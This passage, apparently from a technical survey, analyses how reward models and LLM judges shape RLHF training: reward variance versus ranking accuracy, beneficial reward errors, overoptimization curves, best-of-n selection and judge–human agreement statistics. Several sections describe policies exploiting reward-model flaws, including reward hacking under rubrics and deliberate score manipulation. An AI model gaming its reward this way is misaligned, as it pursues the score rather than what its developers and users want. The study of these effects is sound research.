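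The sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This kept every ranking correct but removed nearly all the training signal from those prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
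| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

To compare the reward models fairly, the researchers first rescaled each one so that its scores had a variance of 1 over 5,000 outputs, ten for each of 500 prompts. Reward variance on this scale is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which can't help the policy choose a better answer to any given prompt.

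They then trained the policy with RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each output's reward with the rewards of other outputs for the same prompt. Training with the perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model raised the ground truth reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model could raise the ground truth reward more than training on the ground truth itself.

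The next table gives Pearson correlations with the increase in reward after one epoch, which here means half a pass through the prompts.

| Measured before training | Increase in the reward used for training | Increase in ground truth reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs | −0.93 | −0.51 |
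| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

Variance almost fully predicts how fast the policy raises the score it is trained on. Whether the ground truth reward also rises depends on both variance and accuracy, which would explain why the combined measure does best in the last column.

These correlations cover only six reward models, and the negative ones for accuracy on the policy's own outputs depend on the sixth, which was deliberately flattened. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and this kind of accuracy have a correlation above 0.99, so those five can't show which of the two matters. The sixth separates them and confirms that a flat reward model slows training. But because it is artificial, it is weak evidence of how often accurate reward models are this flat in practice.

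The link to ground truth reward was also weaker in three further experiments with the smaller Pythia-1B. The correlation fell to 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39 for variance, and was 0.89, 0.29 and 0.73 for the combined measure. In one of these experiments, accuracy on the policy's own outputs had a higher Spearman correlation (0.77) than variance did (0.60).

The choice of algorithm may also matter. Standard GRPO divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, which should partly offset low variance. The experiments with the deliberately flattened reward model all used RLOO.

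The advantage of high variance applies to short training runs. If training on an imperfect reward model continues for long enough, the ground truth reward levels off sooner than it would if the model were trained on the ground truth itself, and it may fall. Training with accurate reward models also tends to reach a given ground truth reward at a lower KL divergence.

### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

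Narrow is a bad choice for the policy in the example because that policy never writes D. If another policy wrote D half the time and divided the rest among A, B and C in the same proportions as before, Narrow's scores would stay the same, but its reward variance would rise from 0.000065 to 0.99. This policy would quickly learn to avoid D. Narrow's benchmark accuracy would be the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the policy.

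Razin and colleagues formalize this idea in a third theorem, in which training with each of two reward models is fast for one group of policies and arbitrarily slow for the other. They also tested it with four public reward models and six policies. The table shows the increase in ground truth reward for three of the policies. Llama-3.2-1B SFT and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct share a base model but differ in their later training.

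| Reward model | RewardBench score | Llama-3.2-1B SFT | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Pythia-2.8B SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.278 | 0.124 | 0.167 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.280 | 0.105 | 0.140 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.320 | 0.097 | 0.131 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.274 | 0.101 | 0.094 |

RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best of the four reward models for one version of Llama and the worst for the other. The poor PPO results in RewardBench 2 for reward models of a different lineage may also reflect this dependence on the policy. A general benchmark was still useful here, since the RewardBench leader gave the highest average gain for four of the six policies, though one of those leads was within the variation between runs.

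RM-Gemma-2B shows that variance can't replace accuracy. It had the highest reward variance for all six policies and produced the largest increase in its own score for each one. But it was never the best reward model by ground truth reward, and it was the worst for four of the six policies.

A single quantity can capture both requirements. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, use the fact that, over a small training step, the average of any measured property of the outputs changes roughly in proportion to

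covariance(property, reward)

across the policy's own answers to the same prompt. If the property is ground truth reward, this covariance equals the correlation between the two rewards times both their standard deviations. In the four-answer example, Narrow has the better correlation (0.97 against 0.53), but Wide has so much more spread that its covariance is 35 times as large.

To test such forecasts, Wang and colleagues edited a reward model to give more or less credit for features such as headings, lists and closing summaries. They made all their forecasts before starting 54 training runs from six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. For headings, lists and length, the forecasts explained 82% of the change after 200 training steps.

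They also forecast how each edit would affect the gap between the training reward and a reward from stronger judges. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the actual one. By step 200, the ranking of the edits in the main experiment had reversed, although three real upgrades to the reward model kept their order. A measurement on the starting policy can go out of date quickly because the policy soon writes different answers.

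### When a wrong score helps

Reward variance can start high and collapse during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows how this can happen even when the policy trains on the ground truth reward. In the paper's example, the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all the rest −1.

Suppose the policy starts by writing the mediocre answer 93.9% of the time, a bad one 6% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time. Its average reward is 0.69. In the simplest case, where learning about one answer doesn't affect the others, the upward push on each answer is

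probability × (reward − average reward)

This comes to about 0.10 for the mediocre answer and 0.0003 for the best one. Both rewards are above average, but the mediocre answer is sampled far more often. As the mediocre answer's probability rises, the best answer becomes even rarer. Soon nearly every sample scores 0.8, the variance is close to zero, and training stalls.

Now suppose a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average reward drops to −0.998, and only the best answer scores above it, so that answer's probability rises from the start. The error also lowers the initial reward variance from 0.18 to 0.004. In this case, training reaches the best answer sooner with the reward that has less initial variance.

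Shang and colleagues prove that the mediocre answer can delay training for arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough. If the best answer's initial probability is p, the time to get close to the maximum reward grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) with the correct reward, and at most as fast as 1/p with the wrong one. The ratio of these bounds grows slowly as p shrinks, and is about 3, ignoring constants, when p is one in a million.

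The proof assumes that outputs share no features, which isn't true of language models. When the best answer and a mediocre one are similar, learning one helps with the other, and giving credit for the mediocre answer may even be necessary.

Shang and colleagues sort errors by their effect on training:

- **Harmful errors** include giving a bad answer a higher score than the best one, which can make the policy learn the bad answer. Giving a common bad answer a middling score can also stall training.
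- **Benign errors** involve answers that the policy hardly ever writes, or bad and middling answers whose wrong scores are still below the policy's average.
- **Beneficial errors** give a low score to a mediocre answer that is more common than the best one.

Ranking accuracy counts all of these the same way whenever they put a pair in the wrong order.

### Partial credit

The same problem can arise when a program checks the answers. Shang and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B prompts with two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb and making each word begin with the next letter of the alphabet. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, while the other gave one point only when the model followed both.

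When the policy initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy learned both instructions in roughly half the runs and neither in the rest. When the policy initially followed both instructions at similar rates, either reward tended to work well.

A large difference in initial rates doesn't always cause a stall. With some other pairs of instructions, the policy learned both under partial credit even though one started much easier, and in one such case the all-or-nothing reward failed. When the policy almost never gets everything right, an all-or-nothing reward has almost no variance for it to learn from. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work that got better results in this situation by starting with partial credit and switching to all-or-nothing later.

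### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues also changed the accuracy score so that it forgives errors that are unlikely to do harm. Instead of requiring the chosen answer to score highest, *harm-aware accuracy* counts a test item as correct if

highest rejected score < max(chosen score, policy's average score)

To estimate the average, they sample ten answers to the prompt from the policy. Suppose a reward model gives the chosen answer 0.2 and the rejected answer 0.3. This is an error under ordinary accuracy. If the policy's own answers average 0.5, it is not an error under harm-aware accuracy, because training would still make the rejected answer less likely. If they average 0.1, it still counts as an error.

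They compared the two scores using 13 reward models and four policies, with three RLOO runs for each combination. ArmoRM again supplied the ground truth reward. The table below shows approximate Spearman correlations, based on the published results, between each score and the increase in ground truth reward. The last two columns show how much of the best available increase a team would lose by picking the reward model with the highest score.

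| Policy | Correlation, ordinary accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware accuracy | Loss, ordinary accuracy | Loss, harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.13 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy helped with the two Llama policies, where it identified the best reward model, although no correlation reached 0.4 for any policy. It hardly changed the correlation for OLMo and led to a worse choice of reward model. For Qwen, the two scores were almost identical for every reward model, probably because this policy had no instruction training and its answers scored so low that few rejected answers fell below their average.

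These accuracies come from prompts that the policies trained on. When Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead, both versions correlated negatively with the increase in ground truth reward. They suggest that better scoring rules may not be enough, because a ranking contains only coarse information about the ground truth reward and benchmarks often lack the prompts and answers that matter in training.

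One reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, had an ordinary accuracy of 82.8%. Training OLMo with it increased the ground truth reward by 0.281, the most of any of the 13 reward models, but training the larger Llama policy with it gave the smallest increase, 0.220. With the smaller Llama policy, the ground truth reward fell by 1.945, and a GPT judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the original's less than 1% of the time. This failure wasn't apparent from the reward model's harm-aware accuracy for that policy, which was 85.0%, higher than that of four others that had increased the ground truth reward by between 0.35 and 0.42.

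## What optimization does to a small error

A reward model's accuracy is an average over test items, but optimization searches for the outputs with the highest scores. An output can score very high because it is very good or because the reward model badly overestimates it, and these overestimates matter more the harder a system searches.

People often cite Goodhart's law here, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in the 1970s. How much damage to expect from optimizing a measure depends on the kind of error it contains.

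### Random noise

Suppose that score = quality + noise, where quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. If we pick an output because it has the score s, its expected quality is

s × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

This follows because, for normal variables, the best prediction of quality from the score is a straight line through the averages. The line's slope is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. The noise is independent of quality, so that covariance equals Var(quality).

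Expected quality is the same fraction of every score. If noise and quality have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so an output that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3. The winning output's score therefore overstates its quality. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth. But a higher score still means higher expected quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same formula and concludes that this sort of noise can't by itself make the ground truth reward fall.

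Pairwise accuracy depends on the correlation r between score and quality, which is the square root of the fraction above. Take two random outputs and compare their difference in score with their difference in quality. These differences also have correlation r. We can picture them as the positions of a random point along two lines that cross at an angle θ, where cos θ = r. The positions have opposite signs for a share θ/π of all directions, and those are the pairs that the reward model gets wrong. Hence

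pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With equal variances, r is 0.71 and the angle is 45 degrees, so the reward model gets 45/180 of the pairs wrong and has an accuracy of 75%.

Under best-of-16, this reward model achieves 71% of the possible gain in quality, even though it misorders a quarter of all pairs. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect reward model would raise quality by that amount. The noisy one raises it by 0.71 × 1.77, or 1.25 standard deviations. The noisy model's gain keeps growing as more outputs are drawn, reaching 1.77 standard deviations for best-of-100 and 2.29 for best-of-1,000.

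### One worthless output in a hundred

A reward model could rank everything correctly except for 1% of the policy's outputs, which are worthless but get the top score. When it compares two of the policy's outputs drawn at random, it makes a mistake only if exactly one is worthless. This happens with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, so its accuracy is about 98%. Its accuracy could be 100% on a benchmark of answers from other language models, because those models may never write this kind of output.

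Best-of-n picks a worthless output whenever the n outputs include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That probability is 4% for n = 4, 15% for n = 16, 63% for n = 100 and over 99.9% for n = 1,000.

Training with a KL penalty gives almost the same numbers. As in the earlier four-answer example, the optimal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescales. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the worthless outputs are the ones that score above 0.99. With β = 0.01, the optimal policy produces a worthless output 63% of the time. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is 3.6, the same as for best-of-100.

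The 1% figure is invented, but there is good reason to expect real errors among the highest scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) explains that strong optimization pushes a policy toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. Superficial signs of quality can then dominate the score.

### Accuracy among the best outputs

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this under three assumptions: quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, outputs of equal quality get equal scores, and the reward model only reshuffles the scores without changing their overall distribution. The KL divergence of the optimal policy then depends only on β, whatever the errors are. The policy's average quality weights each output in proportion to exp(u/β), where u is the output's score. With β = 0.1, the top score has about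 22,000 times the weight of the bottom one.

They illustrate this with reward models that reverse the order of only the best or only the worst outputs. The table shows the results of best-of-n with two reward models of this kind and with the two examples above. Each number is the selected output's average percentile in true quality among all the policy's outputs. A random output averages 50.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
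|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 75% | 71 | 83 | 92 | 97 |
| Worthless 1% gets the top score | 98% | 77 | 80 | 37 | below 1 |
| Best half in reverse order | 75% | 66 | 56 | 51 | 50 |
| Worst 90% in reverse order | 19% | 45 | 79 | 99 | 99.9 |

The reward model with 98% accuracy is the best of the four for n = 4 and the worst for n = 1,000. The one with 19% accuracy is far worse than a coin flip on random pairs, but it ranks the best tenth of outputs correctly, and at least one of 100 draws almost always comes from that tenth. The two reward models with 75% accuracy end up 47 points apart.

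Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea in training. Their reward came from rubrics, lists of weighted criteria that a language model checks one by one. They improved the initial rubrics by asking GPT-4.1 what distinguished two answers to the same prompt. The answers came from either a good model or a stronger one. Then they measured how well each set of rubrics ranked pairs of weaker and stronger outputs, and used each set to train Qwen3-8B-Base.

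| Answers used to improve the rubrics | Accuracy on weaker outputs | Accuracy on stronger outputs | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 40.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One pair from the good model | 67.9% | 42.2% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One pair from the stronger model | 66.7% | 45.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four pairs from the stronger model | 68.9% | 49.2% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
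| Four pairs from a range of strong models | 69.8% | 47.9% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The win rates are against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Some accuracies are below 50% because ties counted as wrong. Policy quality mostly follows accuracy on the stronger outputs, as the theorem predicts, though the last row is an exception. With 1,000 prompts per test, the smaller differences in accuracy could be due to chance. In longer runs, the policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then got rapidly worse, while those trained on the best rubrics maintained their quality much longer.

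A correctly applied rubric can still omit something important. In a medical training run described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not.

### Very large errors and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the scores, so a KL penalty can fail to contain a very large error. Suppose a reward model gives 1,000 points to a bad output that the policy writes once in a million attempts. Raising that output's probability to 1% adds about 10 points to the average reward but only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. The policy can write the same things as before the other 99% of the time, so its quality need not improve.

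*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If the scores are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme score falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the starting policy close to zero. When reward model errors cause the extreme scores, these policies may be no better than the starting one. The theorem doesn't show that training would find them.

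They also prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's expected quality grow without bound. This result depends on independence, which is missing from the example with worthless outputs. No error there is unusually large, but the largest overestimates all belong to the worst outputs.

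Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models to see which case applies in practice, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. For one of the models, they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of more than 13. This is evidence against the extreme version of the problem in those reward models. It isn't evidence that the policy would keep improving, because Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

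### The overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of overoptimization in 2022, with models from the GPT-3 series. A reward model with 6 billion parameters provided the ground truth reward and labeled pairs of outputs. The researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimized a policy against each one. They described the resulting change in ground truth reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

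best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

In these formulas, α and β are fitted numbers that depend on the reward model, and β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

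The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data improved results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard the two methods optimize.

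To explain the curves, Gao and colleagues use Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects. In the regressional type, optimization selects partly for noise, which makes the rise less steep. Gao and colleagues connect this effect with α. In the extremal type, optimization reaches unfamiliar outputs where the score no longer tracks quality. They think this causes most of the decline and connect it with β. In the causal type, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but lengthening an answer doesn't make it more informative. In the adversarial type, the policy deliberately manipulates the score, which they thought their models were too weak to do.

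Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data. They found weak evidence for this under best-of-1,000. A component metric is more likely to predict this when the reward models are closely related, as they were here and in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

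Direct alignment methods such as DPO have no separate reward model, but they overoptimize too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of Pythia to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They used GPT-4 to compare the results with summaries written by people. As the policies moved further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak constraint on KL divergence, the best policy often appeared after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted them about equally well.

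A policy trained this way has an implicit reward proportional to log(trained probability / starting probability), so Rafailov and colleagues could measure the reward's ranking accuracy. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate. For IPO, the relation was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures. It disappeared among models of the same size.

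### The 2026 revision

The 2022 formulas leave out how α and β depend on the amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues varied the amount but found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

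√min(log M, K)

Their theory treats the quality of each output as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a share p of all outputs is relevant to a given prompt, no method can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and, in this model, contain no information about any others, so the gain can't exceed what the best of the compared outputs offers. For normal draws, that is at most about σ√(2 log(2M)) above the average. A KL budget of K restricts selection in a similar way, since best-of-n uses a KL divergence of roughly log n. Aouad and colleagues also prove that some choice of comparisons gets within a constant factor of the limit.

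This suggests letting the KL budget grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves information in the preference data unused, and a larger one mainly adds opportunities to exploit errors. Returns to more data also diminish very quickly. When data is the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, which, ignoring constants, means going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. They had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, then paired the answers to make 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then recorded the highest average ground truth reward that best-of-n reached for any n on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers each.

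For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak (R² = 0.992), compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across all three sizes, with accurate or noisy labels, R² for √log M ranged from 0.947 to 0.992. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but barely distinguish √log M from log M, which fitted slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy labels.

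Each peak is measured at the n that maximizes the ground truth reward, which a developer would have to estimate. The rule predicts the height of the peak but not how fast the reward falls beyond it. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies. They tested best-of-n and an idealized form of KL-penalized training that reweights a fixed set of answers. Their results may not carry over to trained policies, because in RewardBench 2 the reward models that did best with best-of-n did poorly under PPO.

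### When more optimization does no harm

A reward model can be wrong without causing any decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true reward. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is perfect, so best-of-n keeps improving as n grows. The distance a policy moves from its starting point doesn't determine the damage either, because the policy can move far in a direction where the reward model is accurate or reach a flaw close to where it started.

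Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four patterns that the true reward can follow as optimization gets stronger:

- It can rise throughout, as with independent noise.
- It can rise and then fall. The reward model that favors worthless outputs does this, with a peak around n = 9.
- It can fall and then rise. With the worst 90% in reverse order, the average percentile drops to 42 at n = 3 before it climbs to 99.
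- It can fall from the start, for example when the reward model prefers worse outputs at every level.

They state that there is never more than one turning point, but this can't be true for every pattern of errors. Suppose that, with the reward model that reverses the worst 90%, one output in 10,000 is also worthless but gets the top score. As n grows, the average percentile first falls, then rises to about 98 at n = 100, and then drops to almost zero by n = 100,000.

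Khalaf and colleagues also give a condition for the turning point in soft best-of-n, a variant that usually but not always picks the highest-scoring output. True reward stops improving when its covariance with the score's percentile reaches zero among the outputs the system currently selects. That covariance can be negative among the selected outputs even if it is strongly positive over all outputs, as a high accuracy would suggest.

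One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a reward model altered to be wrong only about its highest-scoring answers. Even when this affected just the top 5%, the true reward eventually fell as n increased. Soft best-of-n with a well-chosen setting did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from roughly n = 50. The true reward also rose and then fell with some reward models trained in the normal way on noisy labels. Others conflicted with the true reward from the start, in which case the best policy is the original one.

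Finding the right setting requires a sample of outputs with trustworthy scores, perhaps from people or a stronger reward model. Other methods change the selection rule. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n on grade-school math problems rises and then falls as n grows, while a more pessimistic version keeps improving. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that ordinary best-of-n is optimal for win rate if n is well chosen, and offers a variant that doesn't get worse when n is too large.

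### Training reward and generalization

Even a reward that correctly checks every answer can be a poor predictor of the finished model's performance. *CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of choosing mathematics problems for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The correlation between training reward and accuracy on separate benchmarks was −0.18 across all runs and 0.03 across the averages for the seven selection methods.

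| Training problems | Reward at the end of training | GSM8K (grade-school problems) | AIME 2024 (hard competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR, a curated set | 0.775 | 85.4% | 15.4% |
| Random tenth of the pool | 0.470 | 83.8% | 16.5% |
| Tenth with the weakest response in selected attention heads | 0.265 | 85.8% | 14.9% |
| Full pool | 0.200 | 83.7% | 17.5% |

The 46 selected attention heads are parts of the network that seemed especially important for mathematical reasoning. Training on the problems that activated them least gave the second-lowest reward of the seven conditions but the highest GSM8K accuracy. LIMR gave by far the highest reward, but its GSM8K accuracy was about the same as random selection's and its AIME result was lower.

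This failure differs from overoptimization because the reward was correct for each answer. The conditions used different problems, and a policy that trains on easier ones gets more reward without necessarily learning more. Comparing the final reward across conditions therefore partly compares the difficulty of the training sets. The differences between conditions on the benchmarks were also small, often no larger than the variation between repeated runs, which would keep any correlation low. After training, all seven conditions scored above the original model's 81.2% on GSM8K.

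## Judges: agreement with people and results of training

A judge can replace a reward model in training. It grades each answer, and the policy learns to write answers that get higher grades. Developers also use judges to compare finished models. They often justify both uses by how often the judge's verdicts match people's on a fixed set of answers.

### How 90% agreement can mean very little

A judge can easily reach high agreement with people when most answers deserve the same label. Suppose people and a judge each mark the same 100 answers as acceptable or harmful.

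| | People: acceptable | People: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 89 | 6 | 95 |
| Judge: harmful | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The judge agrees with people on 90 answers, but it finds only one of the seven harmful ones. Cohen's kappa makes this visible. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.07, or 0.887, so

κ = (0.900 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.12

A program that marked everything as acceptable would agree with people 93% of the time but have a kappa of zero. If people and the judge each used the two labels equally often, 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

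A common scale calls a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 "fair" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". How much agreement to expect from a judge depends on how well people agree with each other. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had three experts compare each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer, and the average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.80. They warn against using correlation instead of kappa. In their illustration, a judge that always grades 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of 0.45.

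A judge's kappa also depends on the test set. Norman and colleagues ranked judges by kappa on three benchmarks and got a different order each time. They also checked how often 16 judges changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. Three of the judges changed their verdicts at least 2.4 times as often on a harder benchmark, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more consistent.

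### Grading, ranking and rewarding

When a judge grades single outputs, for example to block harmful answers before users see them, every wrong verdict matters. Its agreement with people on individual items is then almost a direct measure of how well it does the job, provided that the test answers resemble the ones it will grade in use.

When a judge ranks whole models, whether its errors favor one model matters more than how many errors it makes. Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's on 55% of prompts. A judge that reverses 30% of their verdicts at random would pick A on 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3, or 52%, of prompts. That ranks the models correctly, although it takes about 2,500 prompts to distinguish 52% from an even split. A second judge that is wrong on only 10% of prompts, but always in B's favor, would pick A on 45% of prompts and rank the models incorrectly, even though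 its kappa is higher (0.80 versus 0.40).

When a judge supplies the reward in training, its rare errors can become the policy's usual behavior, just as a reward model's can. A judge therefore needs to be right about answers that nobody has written yet. A judge that ranks models well may still fail at this, as Frick and colleagues found for reward models in their human vote experiment.

### Ranking models with a judge

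*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with human votes on 4,000 head-to-head contests between nine AI systems. The median kappa was 0.217. The study compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of systems in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs (36 for nine systems).

| Judges | Tau | Pairs in a different order from the human ranking |
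|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 0.889 | 2 of 36 |
| Two judges | 0.667 | 6 of 36 |
| One judge | 0.167 | 15 of 36 |
| Majority vote of all five | 0.778 | 4 of 36 |

Two of the judges ranked the systems almost as people did, even though the kappas were low overall. Some of the disagreement on single contests is probably due to the votes themselves, since two people often prefer different answers. But the worst judge got 15 pairs of systems in the wrong order, not much better than the 18 expected from a random ranking. Two low-cost judges, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite, agreed with people better than the larger Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet did, both on single contests and on the ranking.

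Kappa had some value here, since the two low-cost judges did better on both measures. But the study points out that, with nine systems, the ranking can't show whether a judge's errors are random or favor particular systems.

On creative work, judges' rankings can agree much less with people's. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests language models on marketing ideas, found a Spearman correlation of typically 0.35 or less between judges' rankings and those of human panels. Changing the judge often reordered the models. Some judges seemed to favor particular models, and a prompt that rewarded clarity, brevity and structure helped models that write that way. The study advises against using judges to select or rank models for this kind of work.

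A judge that treats every model alike can still rank them in the wrong order. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that consistent treatment is enough to identify the right ranking when there are two grades, but not when there are three or more. With two grades, a model with more good answers gets more passes, as long as the judge passes good answers more often than bad ones. With three or more, the ranking also depends on which grades the judge confuses.

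For example, suppose that model A's answers all deserve 1 out of 2, while 40% of model B's deserve 2 and the rest deserve 0. A deserves the higher average, 1.0 compared with 0.8 for B. A judge that correctly gives 2 to answers that deserve it but gives 0 to everything else would give A an average of 0 and B an average of 0.8. It would rank B above A even though it applies the same standard to both models.

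### What agreement between judges means

Human labels are expensive, so developers sometimes check whether several judges agree with each other rather than with people. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested whether this is a good substitute. They studied 42 judges, including fine-tuned variants, on answers in Indian languages. The most informative comparison uses five of these judges and 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life. Three people rated each answer. The table shows the average correlations between pairs of raters.

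| Rubric | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |

On the last two rubrics, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people agreed with each other, but they agreed with people much less. The judges' scores alone would not have revealed this problem. Task quality measures whether the answer meets requirements that a rater can verify, and on that rubric the judges came close to human agreement.

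Combining judges has limited benefit because averaging removes only the errors they don't share. Mukherjee and colleagues compared panels of judges with the average rating of two people, using the third rater as a benchmark. They report the results as angles whose cosines are the correlations. The table converts their averages back to correlations.

| Rubric | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | One person |
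|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Two judges together did better than one person on task quality, but even five did slightly worse than one person on the subjective rubrics. Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate that no panel of such judges, however large, would match a single person on those rubrics.

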